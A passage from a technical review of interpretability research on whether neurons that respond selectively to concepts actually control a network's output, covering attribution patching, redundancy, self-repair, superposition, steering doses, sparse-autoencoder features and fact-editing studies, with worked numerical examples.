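where $h_{s,i}$ is the activation of unit $i$ on picture $s$, $S$ is the number of pictures and $N$ is the number of units. $A_{ij}$ is high when units $i$ and $j$ both have strong connections to the same units in the next layer. The penalty therefore makes units that act on the same targets respond to the same pictures.

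In a digit classifier trained this way, the units in the last layer before the output formed ten clusters, one for each digit. Removing the units selective for one digit mainly damaged recognition of that digit. Without the penalty, the damage from removing a group of units had no clear link to the group's preferred digit. The penalty probably works because it includes the outgoing weights. But the task was easy, and this layer feeds directly into the ten class scores.

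For language models, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes training in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections. Many neurons matched simple concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested. The group of units needed for a task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. Fixing all neurons outside this group at their mean activations preserved performance on the task, while removing the group badly damaged it. These results are stronger evidence that the units control behaviour than a selectivity score is. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the method needs much more computation than ordinary training and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still difficult.

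Making units readable doesn't stop other units from carrying the same features. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model whose units compute simple logical combinations. Removing one readable unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. For comparison, halving the probability of the right token adds about 0.7 nats to the loss. The paper attributes the tiny effect to this redundancy and recommends removing directions instead of single units.

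In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) tried to reduce the redundancy itself. He trained 125-million-parameter language models in which each feed-forward unit combines two detectors, $A$ and $B$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. One kind of unit outputs $A \times B$, which is high only when both detectors are active. The other outputs $A \times (1 - B)$, which is high when $A$ is active and $B$ is not.

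To make the detectors decisive, Oskin penalised values $v$ near the middle of the range with the term $v(1-v)$. At first this ruined them. The average penalty equals

$$\mu(1-\mu) - \text{var},$$

where $\mu$ is the detector's mean and var is its variance. A detector that is fully on for half of all tokens has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A detector stuck at 1 also has a penalty of zero, because its mean is 1 and its variance is 0. Most detectors got stuck in this way, and only 2% remained useful. Adding a second penalty for low variance prevented much of this, and after a further change to the units, 78% of the detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin calls these detectors selective, but the term doesn't mean that they match a concept people have a name for.

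He then edited units by adding a word's direction to their writing weights, and measured side effects on tokens where the unit was inactive. For the same intended effect, side effects in layers 6 to 8 were 184 times smaller than in an ordinary model. Much of this difference comes from the design, because an edit to the writing weights adds nothing at a token where the unit's activation is zero. Over all tokens, the edits changed the two models' predictions by similar amounts, 0.019 and 0.026. Side effects were smallest for units whose activation was almost always close to 0 or 1. They tended to be larger for units whose output matched a nameable kind of word, so a clear label was a poor guide to which units to edit.

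Even in this model, removing a single $A \times B$ unit typically had almost no effect, although removing all of them added 0.65 nats to the loss. Oskin therefore added a penalty on the average squared correlation between detectors, which discourages several of them from carrying the same information. Changing one concept had previously required editing about 562 units, but with the strongest penalty, editing one unit was enough, and the side effects were roughly a hundred times smaller. The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed about the same, at 23.9% compared with 23.2%.

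The units became easier to edit even though the share of selective detectors fell from 78% to 62%. Oskin trained each version only once and did not test whether a model that shares fewer parts between concepts performs worse on unfamiliar combinations of those concepts.

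## Theory: why a selective unit may not control the output

The effect of a small edit is roughly the change in the unit's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that unit. If $M$ is an output score, such as the score for "forest", and an edit changes a unit's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$, then

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,\delta.$$

Ablating a unit to zero makes $\delta = -a$. A selectivity score describes how $a$ varies across inputs, so it shows on which inputs ablation will change the activation most. It does not measure the sensitivity, $\partial M/\partial a$, which was the unit's outgoing weight in the forest-and-street network but in a deeper network also depends on the layers between the unit and the output.

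The output's sensitivity to a unit also depends on the input, which is why turning on the same door units added doors to buildings but almost never to the sky.

### Edits too large for the formula

The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the edited unit, which works only for small changes. Researchers often use it anyway, under the name attribution patching, because one backward pass through the network gives the output's sensitivity to every unit, while measuring the effects exactly would take a separate run for each edit. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between a model's components. The agreement was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

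Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of this kind of error to curvature, meaning that the sensitivity itself changes as the activation does. For a single unit, the formula's error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2}\,\delta^2$$

plus a remainder that is usually smaller. The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the unit. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the unit's own curvature gave errors of over 750%, worse than no correction. So even a complete description of how a unit responds to its inputs would not show what a large edit does.

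The errors can be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error.

### Redundancy

Suppose two tree units each add 4 to a sum $z$, and everything else adds a total of −2. The network converts $z$ into a probability of "forest" with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which flattens out as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

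| Units removed | Sum | Probability of "forest" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 | – |
| Either one | 2 | 0.881 | 0.117 |
| Both | −2 | 0.119 | 0.878 |

Removing both units does almost four times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. This is why Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively.

The first-order formula underestimates the units' importance even more than single removals do. At a sum of 6 the curve is nearly flat, so the formula predicts a drop of only 0.010 for removing one unit, when the true drop is 0.117. Adding the curvature term raises the prediction to 0.030. Zhang and Wang also describe a version that divides the edit into smaller steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one. With four steps, it predicts 0.105. *AtP* (2024) reports the same problem in attention layers, where saturation makes gradient estimates miss important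 components.

As with the sentiment neuron, forcing a unit on can change the output more than removing it. On a photo without trees, where the sum is −2, forcing one tree unit on raises the probability of "forest" from 0.119 to 0.881.

Later layers, where selective units are more common, may also be more redundant. A layer computes its activations from the layer before it, so it cannot contain more information about the class than that layer does. Yet in Amjad and colleagues' digit classifiers, single units carried more information about the class in the deeper layer. Since the layer as a whole could not have gained information, its units probably repeat one another.

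### Compensation by later layers

In the logistic example, the second unit's activation stays the same when the first is removed, but later layers in a language model can change what they add in response to a removal. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score of the correct word. A later backup layer adds nothing while that contribution is present, but adds 3 when it is missing. The first layer's direct effect on the score is 3, but the total effect of removing it is 0.

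McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found partial compensation of this kind in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to a middle layer, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the predicted token's score. Some later attention layers contributed more, and some late feed-forward layers lowered the score less. These feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, and they did so less once the replaced layer was no longer raising it.

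Dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts, but it can't explain this effect because Google DeepMind trained the model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may compensate more for the removal of more important components.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to single attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. In one example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's own contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

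Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before later parts of the model use it. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and normalisation enlarges the remainder by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

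The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on what replaces its output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small model on the tokens where it contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens, while substituting its output from other text shrank it on 91%. When the stream shrinks, layer normalisation scales up what remains, which can partly compensate for the missing head. Zero ablation can therefore make a component look less important than it is.

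Layers also counteract one another when nobody has edited anything. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote to the stream. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. If an edit adds an amount $\Delta$ along some direction and the next layer responds by adding $\lambda\Delta$, the stream keeps

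$$(1 + \lambda)\,\Delta.$$

For the strongest directions in a layer's output, the values of $\lambda$ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. An edit of size 2 would shrink to 0 if $\lambda$ were −1 and grow to 3 if $\lambda$ were 0.5.

When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but its ability to do so began to weaken when they increased the output further. They suggest this may be why steering a model often takes very strong interventions, though they did not test this on steering itself. None of these three studies measured how much later layers compensate for the loss of a single selective neuron, which is a much smaller change than removing a layer or a head.

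### Superposition

A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features share units. Researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks and showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way.

Suppose two units represent three features: trees, cars and faces. Each feature has its own pair of activations, at 120 degrees to the others:

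- trees: (1, 0)
- cars: (−0.5, 0.87)
- faces: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. For a photo of a car, this gives 1 for the car feature and 0 for the others. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely appear together.

Unit 1 is positive only for trees, so a researcher would label it a tree unit. Editing it on the car photo has the following effects:

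| Value of unit 1 | Trees | Cars | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (unedited) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 (its value on a tree photo) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Ablating the tree unit removes a quarter of the car signal from a photo with no trees. Forcing the unit on adds a full tree signal but removes three quarters of the car signal. Changing only the tree reading would require either a different edit for each photo or an edit along a direction that leaves the other readings unchanged. No such direction exists with three features in two units, although a layer with many units may have some that come close. This is why some researchers edit features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units.

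*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied a later toy model, which tended to represent more frequent features better and represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all. If large models behave similarly, some rare concepts may have no clear direction to edit, let alone a unit.

### Combinations of activations that never occur naturally

Training adjusts a network only for the activations its training data produce. An edit can create activations that never occurred in training, and the later layers' response to them may reveal little about how the network normally works. In an extreme case, the translation edits set an LSTM unit to −50, although its natural range was −1 to 1.

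An edit can produce an unnatural combination of activations even when each unit's value is realistic. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Replacing the second unit's 0 on the first input with its 1 from the other input gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that copying single activations between inputs can always produce unnatural combinations unless the natural ones fill a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

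They also give an example of the harm this can do. In a small network, four units feed three units in the next layer, and the network answers "A" if any of those three is active. One of these three units adds the activations of the first two earlier units, subtracts those of the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It is inactive on every natural input. They then edit an input from class B by adding the average difference between the two classes.

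| Input | Four activations | Result before the cut-off | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Class B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −2 | 0 |
| First class B input, edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the edit, the network answers "A", as intended. But the other two units in the next layer, which detect class A on natural inputs, are at zero. The answer comes entirely from the normally inactive unit. An experimenter who checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that the edit had activated the units the network normally uses to recognise A.

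The newly active unit can also cause side effects. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, which depends partly on a signal from elsewhere in the network. In their example, that signal must exceed 1.25 to turn the class B input into a C before the edit, but only 0.75 afterwards. Tests in which the signal stayed below 0.75 would not reveal this side effect.

Unnatural activations are often harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel out the change, the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues found unnatural activations under each of the three common editing methods they tested, but they point out that this alone doesn't make the conclusions drawn from those methods wrong.

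### Measuring the dose

A larger dose can overcome compensation, but it also takes the network further from its natural activations. Liu (2026, *Leverage Is Not Reach*) proposes a way to compare doses between neurons and predict which ones can change a language model's behaviour before its text breaks down.

The edit adds $t$ times a neuron's writing weights, $v$, to the residual stream, $r$. Normalisation then removes most of the effect of the stream's length, so the important change is in its direction. Liu defines the neuron's budget as

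$$B = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is the dose at which the added numbers are as large overall as the stream itself. With the dose expressed as $g = t/B$, the alignment between the edited stream and the writing weights is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

An alignment of 0 means the two vectors are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way. The formula assumes they start at right angles, which was nearly true for most of the neurons Liu measured.

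If the stream has length 20 and the writing weights have length 0.5, the budget is 40, and a dose of 12 gives $g = 0.3$ and an alignment of 0.29. For a neuron in the same layer whose writing weights have length 2, the budget is only 10, and the same dose gives an alignment of 0.77. A fixed dose can therefore be too weak for one neuron and destructive for another.

Control is possible only if the behaviour changes before the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. Liu calls the alignment at which the behaviour changes the trigger, and the alignment at which the text collapses the ceiling. If the text collapses at a dose of $m^*$ budgets, the ceiling is

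$$\frac{m^*}{\sqrt{1+m^{*2}}}.$$

Suppose the trigger is 0.3. If the collapse coefficient $m^*$ is 1.4, the ceiling is 0.81, so there is a wide window in which the edit works. If $m^*$ is 0.31, the ceiling is 0.296, so the text collapses just before the behaviour would change. With a trigger of 0.29, there would be a narrow window in which the edit works.

These coefficients are realistic. The average coefficient was between 1.37 and 1.79 in seven of the eight models Liu measured, and 0.31 in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Almost all of the length of Gemma's residual stream comes from a single dimension, which may be why a fairly small addition is enough to disrupt it. Gemma also rescales the output of its feed-forward layers before adding it to the stream. Liu forced on four Gemma neurons, and none of them raised the alignment above 0.19, however high the activation.

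One neuron in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, had a trigger of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.84, which correspond to doses of 0.34 and 1.55 budgets. Between those values, the model answered English questions in Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when instructed to answer only in English. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply instead of add, so that "3+4=" produced 12. Its trigger was between 0.3 and 0.4, and its ceiling was also 0.84. Liu also tested ten random neurons with similar budgets in each of the two layers, and none caused the change.

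Neurons that control a model's output may be uncommon. Liu tested 1,200 neurons for one that would make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, and found none. A search of the same size for a neuron that would reverse a sorted list also failed.

### Predicting which neurons will work

Liu acknowledges that the control-window rule is close to a definition, because any edit that changes the behaviour while the text is still coherent must lie between the trigger and the ceiling. The rule is useful only if someone can predict both in advance. Liu estimated the ceiling from the model's weights, one run on ordinary text, and the collapse coefficient for that family of models, and estimated the trigger from the type of behaviour.

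The main test covered a different kind of behaviour from the language and arithmetic examples, using 15 neurons that had played no part in developing Liu's account. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average. Predictions of whether each window would be open or closed were right for 11 neurons, compared with 10 for always predicting "open".

Both correctly predicted closed windows were in Gemma. Three neurons in other models also had closed windows, but Liu had predicted that all three would be open. For the 12 neurons outside Gemma with a predicted ceiling, the predictions had an average error of 0.14, while guessing 0.8 every time would have given 0.13. The test therefore supports the claim that Gemma is harder to control through single neurons, but not the claim that the method can identify which neurons in other models will work.

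The evidence for the budget is stronger. Liu measured the collapse dose for 24 random neurons in each model and found that it generally rose with the budget, although $R^2$ ranged from 0.25 to 0.97. The trigger is harder to predict. Liu tried to estimate it from the effects of small doses, but random neurons gave much the same results as neurons that could control the behaviour, so an editor has to raise the dose step by step and check the model's output.

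### Searching by activation or by gradient

Liu also compared two ways of finding candidate neurons by checking whether each found four neurons in Qwen2.5-3B already known to control a behaviour. The 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of the four. The other method used activation contrast, the difference in a neuron's average activation between two matched sets of prompts. After a filter removed neurons likely to make the text collapse, 19 candidates remained, including all four known neurons.

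Activation contrast is a simple selectivity score, so this result supports using selectivity as a first screen. But the comparison may overstate its value, because Liu generally used activation contrast to find the controlling neurons. Candidates that pass the screen also need further testing. In a search of about 301,000 Llama neurons, the one with the highest contrast had a closed window.

The gradient probably fails here because it measures the effect of a very small dose. Suppose that at dose $t$, one neuron changes the output score by $0.1t$ and another changes it by $0.05t^2$. At a dose of 0.1, the effects are 0.01 and 0.0005, so the first neuron looks far more important. At a dose of 10, the effects are 1 and 5, so the second neuron matters more. The arithmetic neuron in Llama seems to be like the second. Among 61 neurons, it ranked last by gradient and first by curvature. But curvature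 is not a reliable way to search either. In a scan of 200 neurons, it also gave high scores to some that had no effect when Liu edited them.

Gradients can still help find neurons to edit. Park and colleagues used them to find single neurons that controlled whether a model recommended buying or selling shares, and they outperformed selectivity in Singh and Krishna's radar experiments. Liu limits the claim to gradients calculated for the next token. In the share experiment, the model chose between two words, so a next-token gradient could measure the decision directly. But the switch from addition to multiplication appeared only after the model had written about eight tokens.

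## Comparisons with other ways of choosing what to edit

Someone who wants to change a network's behaviour can pick units by what they respond to or by their effect on the output, or can edit a direction instead of a unit. With a language model, asking for the behaviour in the prompt is often enough. Researchers have compared most of these options, though seldom with the same tuning and dose for each method.

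### Neurons that carry a property and neurons a model uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that best reveal a grammatical property are also the ones a model uses. Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT, with 768 neurons in each layer. They ranked the neurons in three ways:

- The linear ranking, which Dalvi and colleagues had used on translation networks, puts the neurons with the largest weights in a trained classifier first.
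- The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations follow bell curves, and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves its classifier's predictions.
- The "probeless" ranking uses no classifier. For a property with two values, such as past and present, it ranks each neuron $j$ by the difference between its mean activations, $|q_j(\text{past}) - q_j(\text{present})|$.

Researchers usually judge such a ranking by training a classifier on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy, but that accuracy also depends on how good the classifier is. For some combinations of language, property and layer, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate using the neurons it ranked lowest than the linear classifier was using the neurons it ranked highest.

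Antverg and Belinkov therefore also edited the neurons. They moved each activation away from the mean for the word's current value and towards the mean for the other value:

$$a_j \to a_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(\text{new}) - q_j(\text{old})\big),$$

where $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same word with only that property changed, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table shows the success rate in layer 12 at the point where editing more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in brackets.

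| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the probeless ranking tends to select neurons the model uses, but the rankings were compared at unequal doses. Suppose one neuron averages 3 on past-tense verbs and 1 on present-tense verbs but varies a lot, while another averages 0.6 and 0.4 and hardly varies. The second may be the better detector, but with $\alpha_j = 8$ the edit moves the first by 16 and the second by only 1.6. The probeless ranking puts the neurons that the edit moves furthest at the top, so it gets the largest dose for a given number of neurons. It also caused more errors overall than the other rankings, as a larger dose would. All three rankings had the same tuning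 and the same measure of side effects.

All three rankings use only activations, so the experiment also doesn't compare ranking units by their response with ranking them by their effect. Sajjad and colleagues classify all three as unconnected with the model's predictions, unlike rankings by ablation or attribution. The simplest score, which is close to a selectivity score, did best.

Ablation was a poor way to compare the rankings. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be set to zero without changing the error rate. For Spanish gender in that layer, zeroing the top 50 neurons in the probeless ranking changed 1% of the predicted words, none of them in the intended way. Shifting the same 50 neurons changed 49% of the predicted words (37% as intended and 12% as side effects).

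### Features that respond and features that produce

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rebuilding a layer's activations, $x$, from a much longer list of numbers, $z$, nearly all of which are zero on any one token:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each number in $z$ is a feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. The encoder weights determine what a feature responds to. Turning a feature up moves the model's activations along its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature's encoder weights and decoder column can differ, as a neuron's reading and writing weights can.

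Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored the two roles separately in two sizes of Gemma 2. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the output. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list.

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. They took the listed token that the model then ranked highest and calculated

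$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the edit minus $P$ without it. The rank hardly matters in practice. A token with a probability of 1% can rank no lower than 100th, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the factor in brackets is at least 0.999.

A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect, and when it was turned up very high, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced coherent sentences about hair. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, and features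 in the last third typically had high output scores.

Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered text from 0.5–0.6 to about 1. Dropping random features made no significant difference. This test is close to circular because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses.

A more independent test used the benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), in which another language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Requiring a minimum output score of 0.1 raised the average overall score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

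Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but this figure compares their filtered features with the scores of 0.191 and 0.140 that AxBench reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gains were 86% and 21%. They tuned the filtered and unfiltered features and measured side effects in the same way, using the dose that worked best for each. But the filtered average leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter. The scores for rival methods came from AxBench, which used a different judge and instructions and kept all the concepts, so the comparison with those methods is even less exact.

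*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also casts doubt on choosing features by response alone. It reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best set for producing it.

Even an estimate of a unit's effect can be a poor substitute for testing it. In the sentiment task of Yu and colleagues, forcing on the three units with the largest estimated effects kept the output stable in 46% of tests, and forcing on the top five did so in 41%. Smaller sets, which the researchers built by testing each added unit, were far more reliable. The researchers tuned the dose for both methods, so a badly chosen dose is unlikely to explain the gap.

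### Directions, fine-tuning and prompts

The AxBench researchers tested ways of making two Gemma models mention a given concept. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers and, for most methods, 144 training examples per concept.

Difference-in-means, one of the simplest methods, subtracts the average activations on text without the concept from those on text with it, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. Antverg and Belinkov's probeless ranking starts from a similar difference but picks out the neurons where it is largest. ReFT-r1 trains a direction both to detect the concept and to produce it. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights.

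The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUROC for telling text with the concept from text without it.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
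| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table. A probe can detect well and steer badly if it uses one unit to cancel noise in another. Suppose unit 1 carries the concept plus some noise, and unit 2 carries only the same noise. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 detects the concept perfectly, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). Adding this direction raises unit 1 but also lowers unit 2, which has nothing to do with the concept. Difference-in-means would give the direction (1, 0), which changes only unit 1.

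Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried 14 values per concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. They used the same measure of side effects for every method. It covers relevance and fluency but not, for example, whether the answer is still correct.

The autoencoders were at a disadvantage because their features had automatic labels, which were based on what activates each feature and were often shallow or wrong. Prompting had an advantage because developers had trained the models to follow instructions. AxBench did not test single neurons, so it can't show whether editing them works better or worse than editing directions or autoencoder features.

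Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels explain much of the autoencoders' poor performance. They relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they calculated a version of F1 that treats the tag as if it applied to only one post in a thousand. If the feature flags a share $r$ of the posts with the tag and a share $f$ of the rest, the score is

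$$\frac{2r}{1 + r + 999f}.$$

A feature that flags 90% of baseball posts and 1% of other posts scores 0.15, while one that flags 50% of baseball posts and 0.1% of others scores 0.40. The formula therefore favours features with few false alarms, even if they miss many examples.

With the 50 best matches per site, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA scores on several sites, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by an output score, but leaving this filter out lowered performance only modestly. These results are good evidence that a strict selectivity score can find features that produce a concept, and they weaken the case that researchers must measure a feature's effects before choosing it.

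The comparison with prompting is fair because it used the same labels, instructions and judge. The LoRA scores came from AxBench's original concepts, so that comparison is weaker. User tags are simpler than many of those concepts, and prompting scores also rose with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength separately for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so different tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement.

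### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disputes a claim often used to justify sparse autoencoders, that behaviour is spread over too many neurons to study or edit. The paper comes from the research organisation Transluce, and its two lead authors also led AxBench.

A circuit here is a small set of units that can carry out a task while all the others stay fixed at their mean activations. The task was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents", and the researchers measured the gap $m$ between the scores for the right and wrong forms. A circuit's faithfulness is

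$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where $m_{\text{full}}$ is the gap in the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ is the gap with every unit fixed. If the gap is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.6 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also fixed the circuit itself and left everything else running. The same ratio should then be close to 0, which would mean that the other units cannot do the task without the circuit.

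In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two) gave nearly perfect results on both tests, about the same number as with autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse because they used the feed-forward network's output, after the writing weights had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method removed the remaining difference between neurons and autoencoder features.

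Arora and colleagues tried both attribution methods on neurons and on autoencoder features, and compared circuits of each size on the same data. They treated units outside a circuit the same way in both cases, and autoencoder circuits could also include the part of the activations that the features failed to reconstruct. The comparison is therefore fair, but it covers only short, formulaic sentences. They measured success by the gap between two verb forms and did not test for side effects on other text.

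The researchers also edited neurons while the model answered questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful labels from 257 with high attribution scores, sorted them into six groups and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For instance, turning down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

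One neuron was labelled as active on "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This shows that some single neurons give useful control in a modern language model, but not that neurons are better to edit than autoencoder features, because the researchers report no matching edit to a feature. They found the neurons by attribution and used the labels only to help sort them afterwards.

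### Finding a fact and changing it

Many researchers edit a component to check that they have found where a network stores something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this check in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already recalled correctly.

They used causal tracing to locate a fact. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers. In one example, the right answer had a probability of 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5.

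The experiments used ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. The size of the tracing effect was a poor guide to where these edits would succeed. Its correlation with editing success was near zero in most layers and slightly negative, at −0.13, in layer 6, ROME's usual target. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

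One reason is that ROME nearly always worked, with an average success score above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the whole explanation, because the result held for other editing methods whose success varied more. Hase and colleagues also tried editing problems closer to tracing, such as erasing a known fact, but tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

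Each method had the same goal in every layer but could change the weights as needed, so the size of the change was not equal across layers. The study measured side effects the same way throughout, by checking whether facts about similar subjects changed, and judging success by this measure led to the same conclusion. The study compared whole layers, so tracing might still be useful for choosing between units within a layer.

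*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested smaller locations. It repeated an earlier experiment that made Alpaca-7B, a small language model, more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Researchers choose the heads by training a probe on each one to tell true answers from false ones. They then add to each chosen head's output the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers. With this edit, changing the chosen heads worked far better than changing random sets of 16.

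Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with one trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the chosen heads, the trained edit was about as good as fine-tuning the model's attention layers, but it was often just as good at random heads. When they trained a separate edit at each of 24 random heads, five of the edits matched the fine-tuned model, although none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

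The simple edit gave the chosen heads an advantage because the same activations determined both the choice and the edit. If a head barely separates true from false answers, the difference between its activations for the two is noisy, so adding that difference does little, even if a better edit at that head would work. The probeless ranking has a similar advantage in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment.

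The edits to chosen and random heads were trained with the same objective and evaluated with the same measures of truthfulness and informativeness, but training could set them to any strength. Although each edit changed only one head, its strength on each token depended on the outputs of all the heads in the layer, so it could use information about truthfulness from the other heads. Repeating the test with a constant strength would show how much this mattered.

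### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

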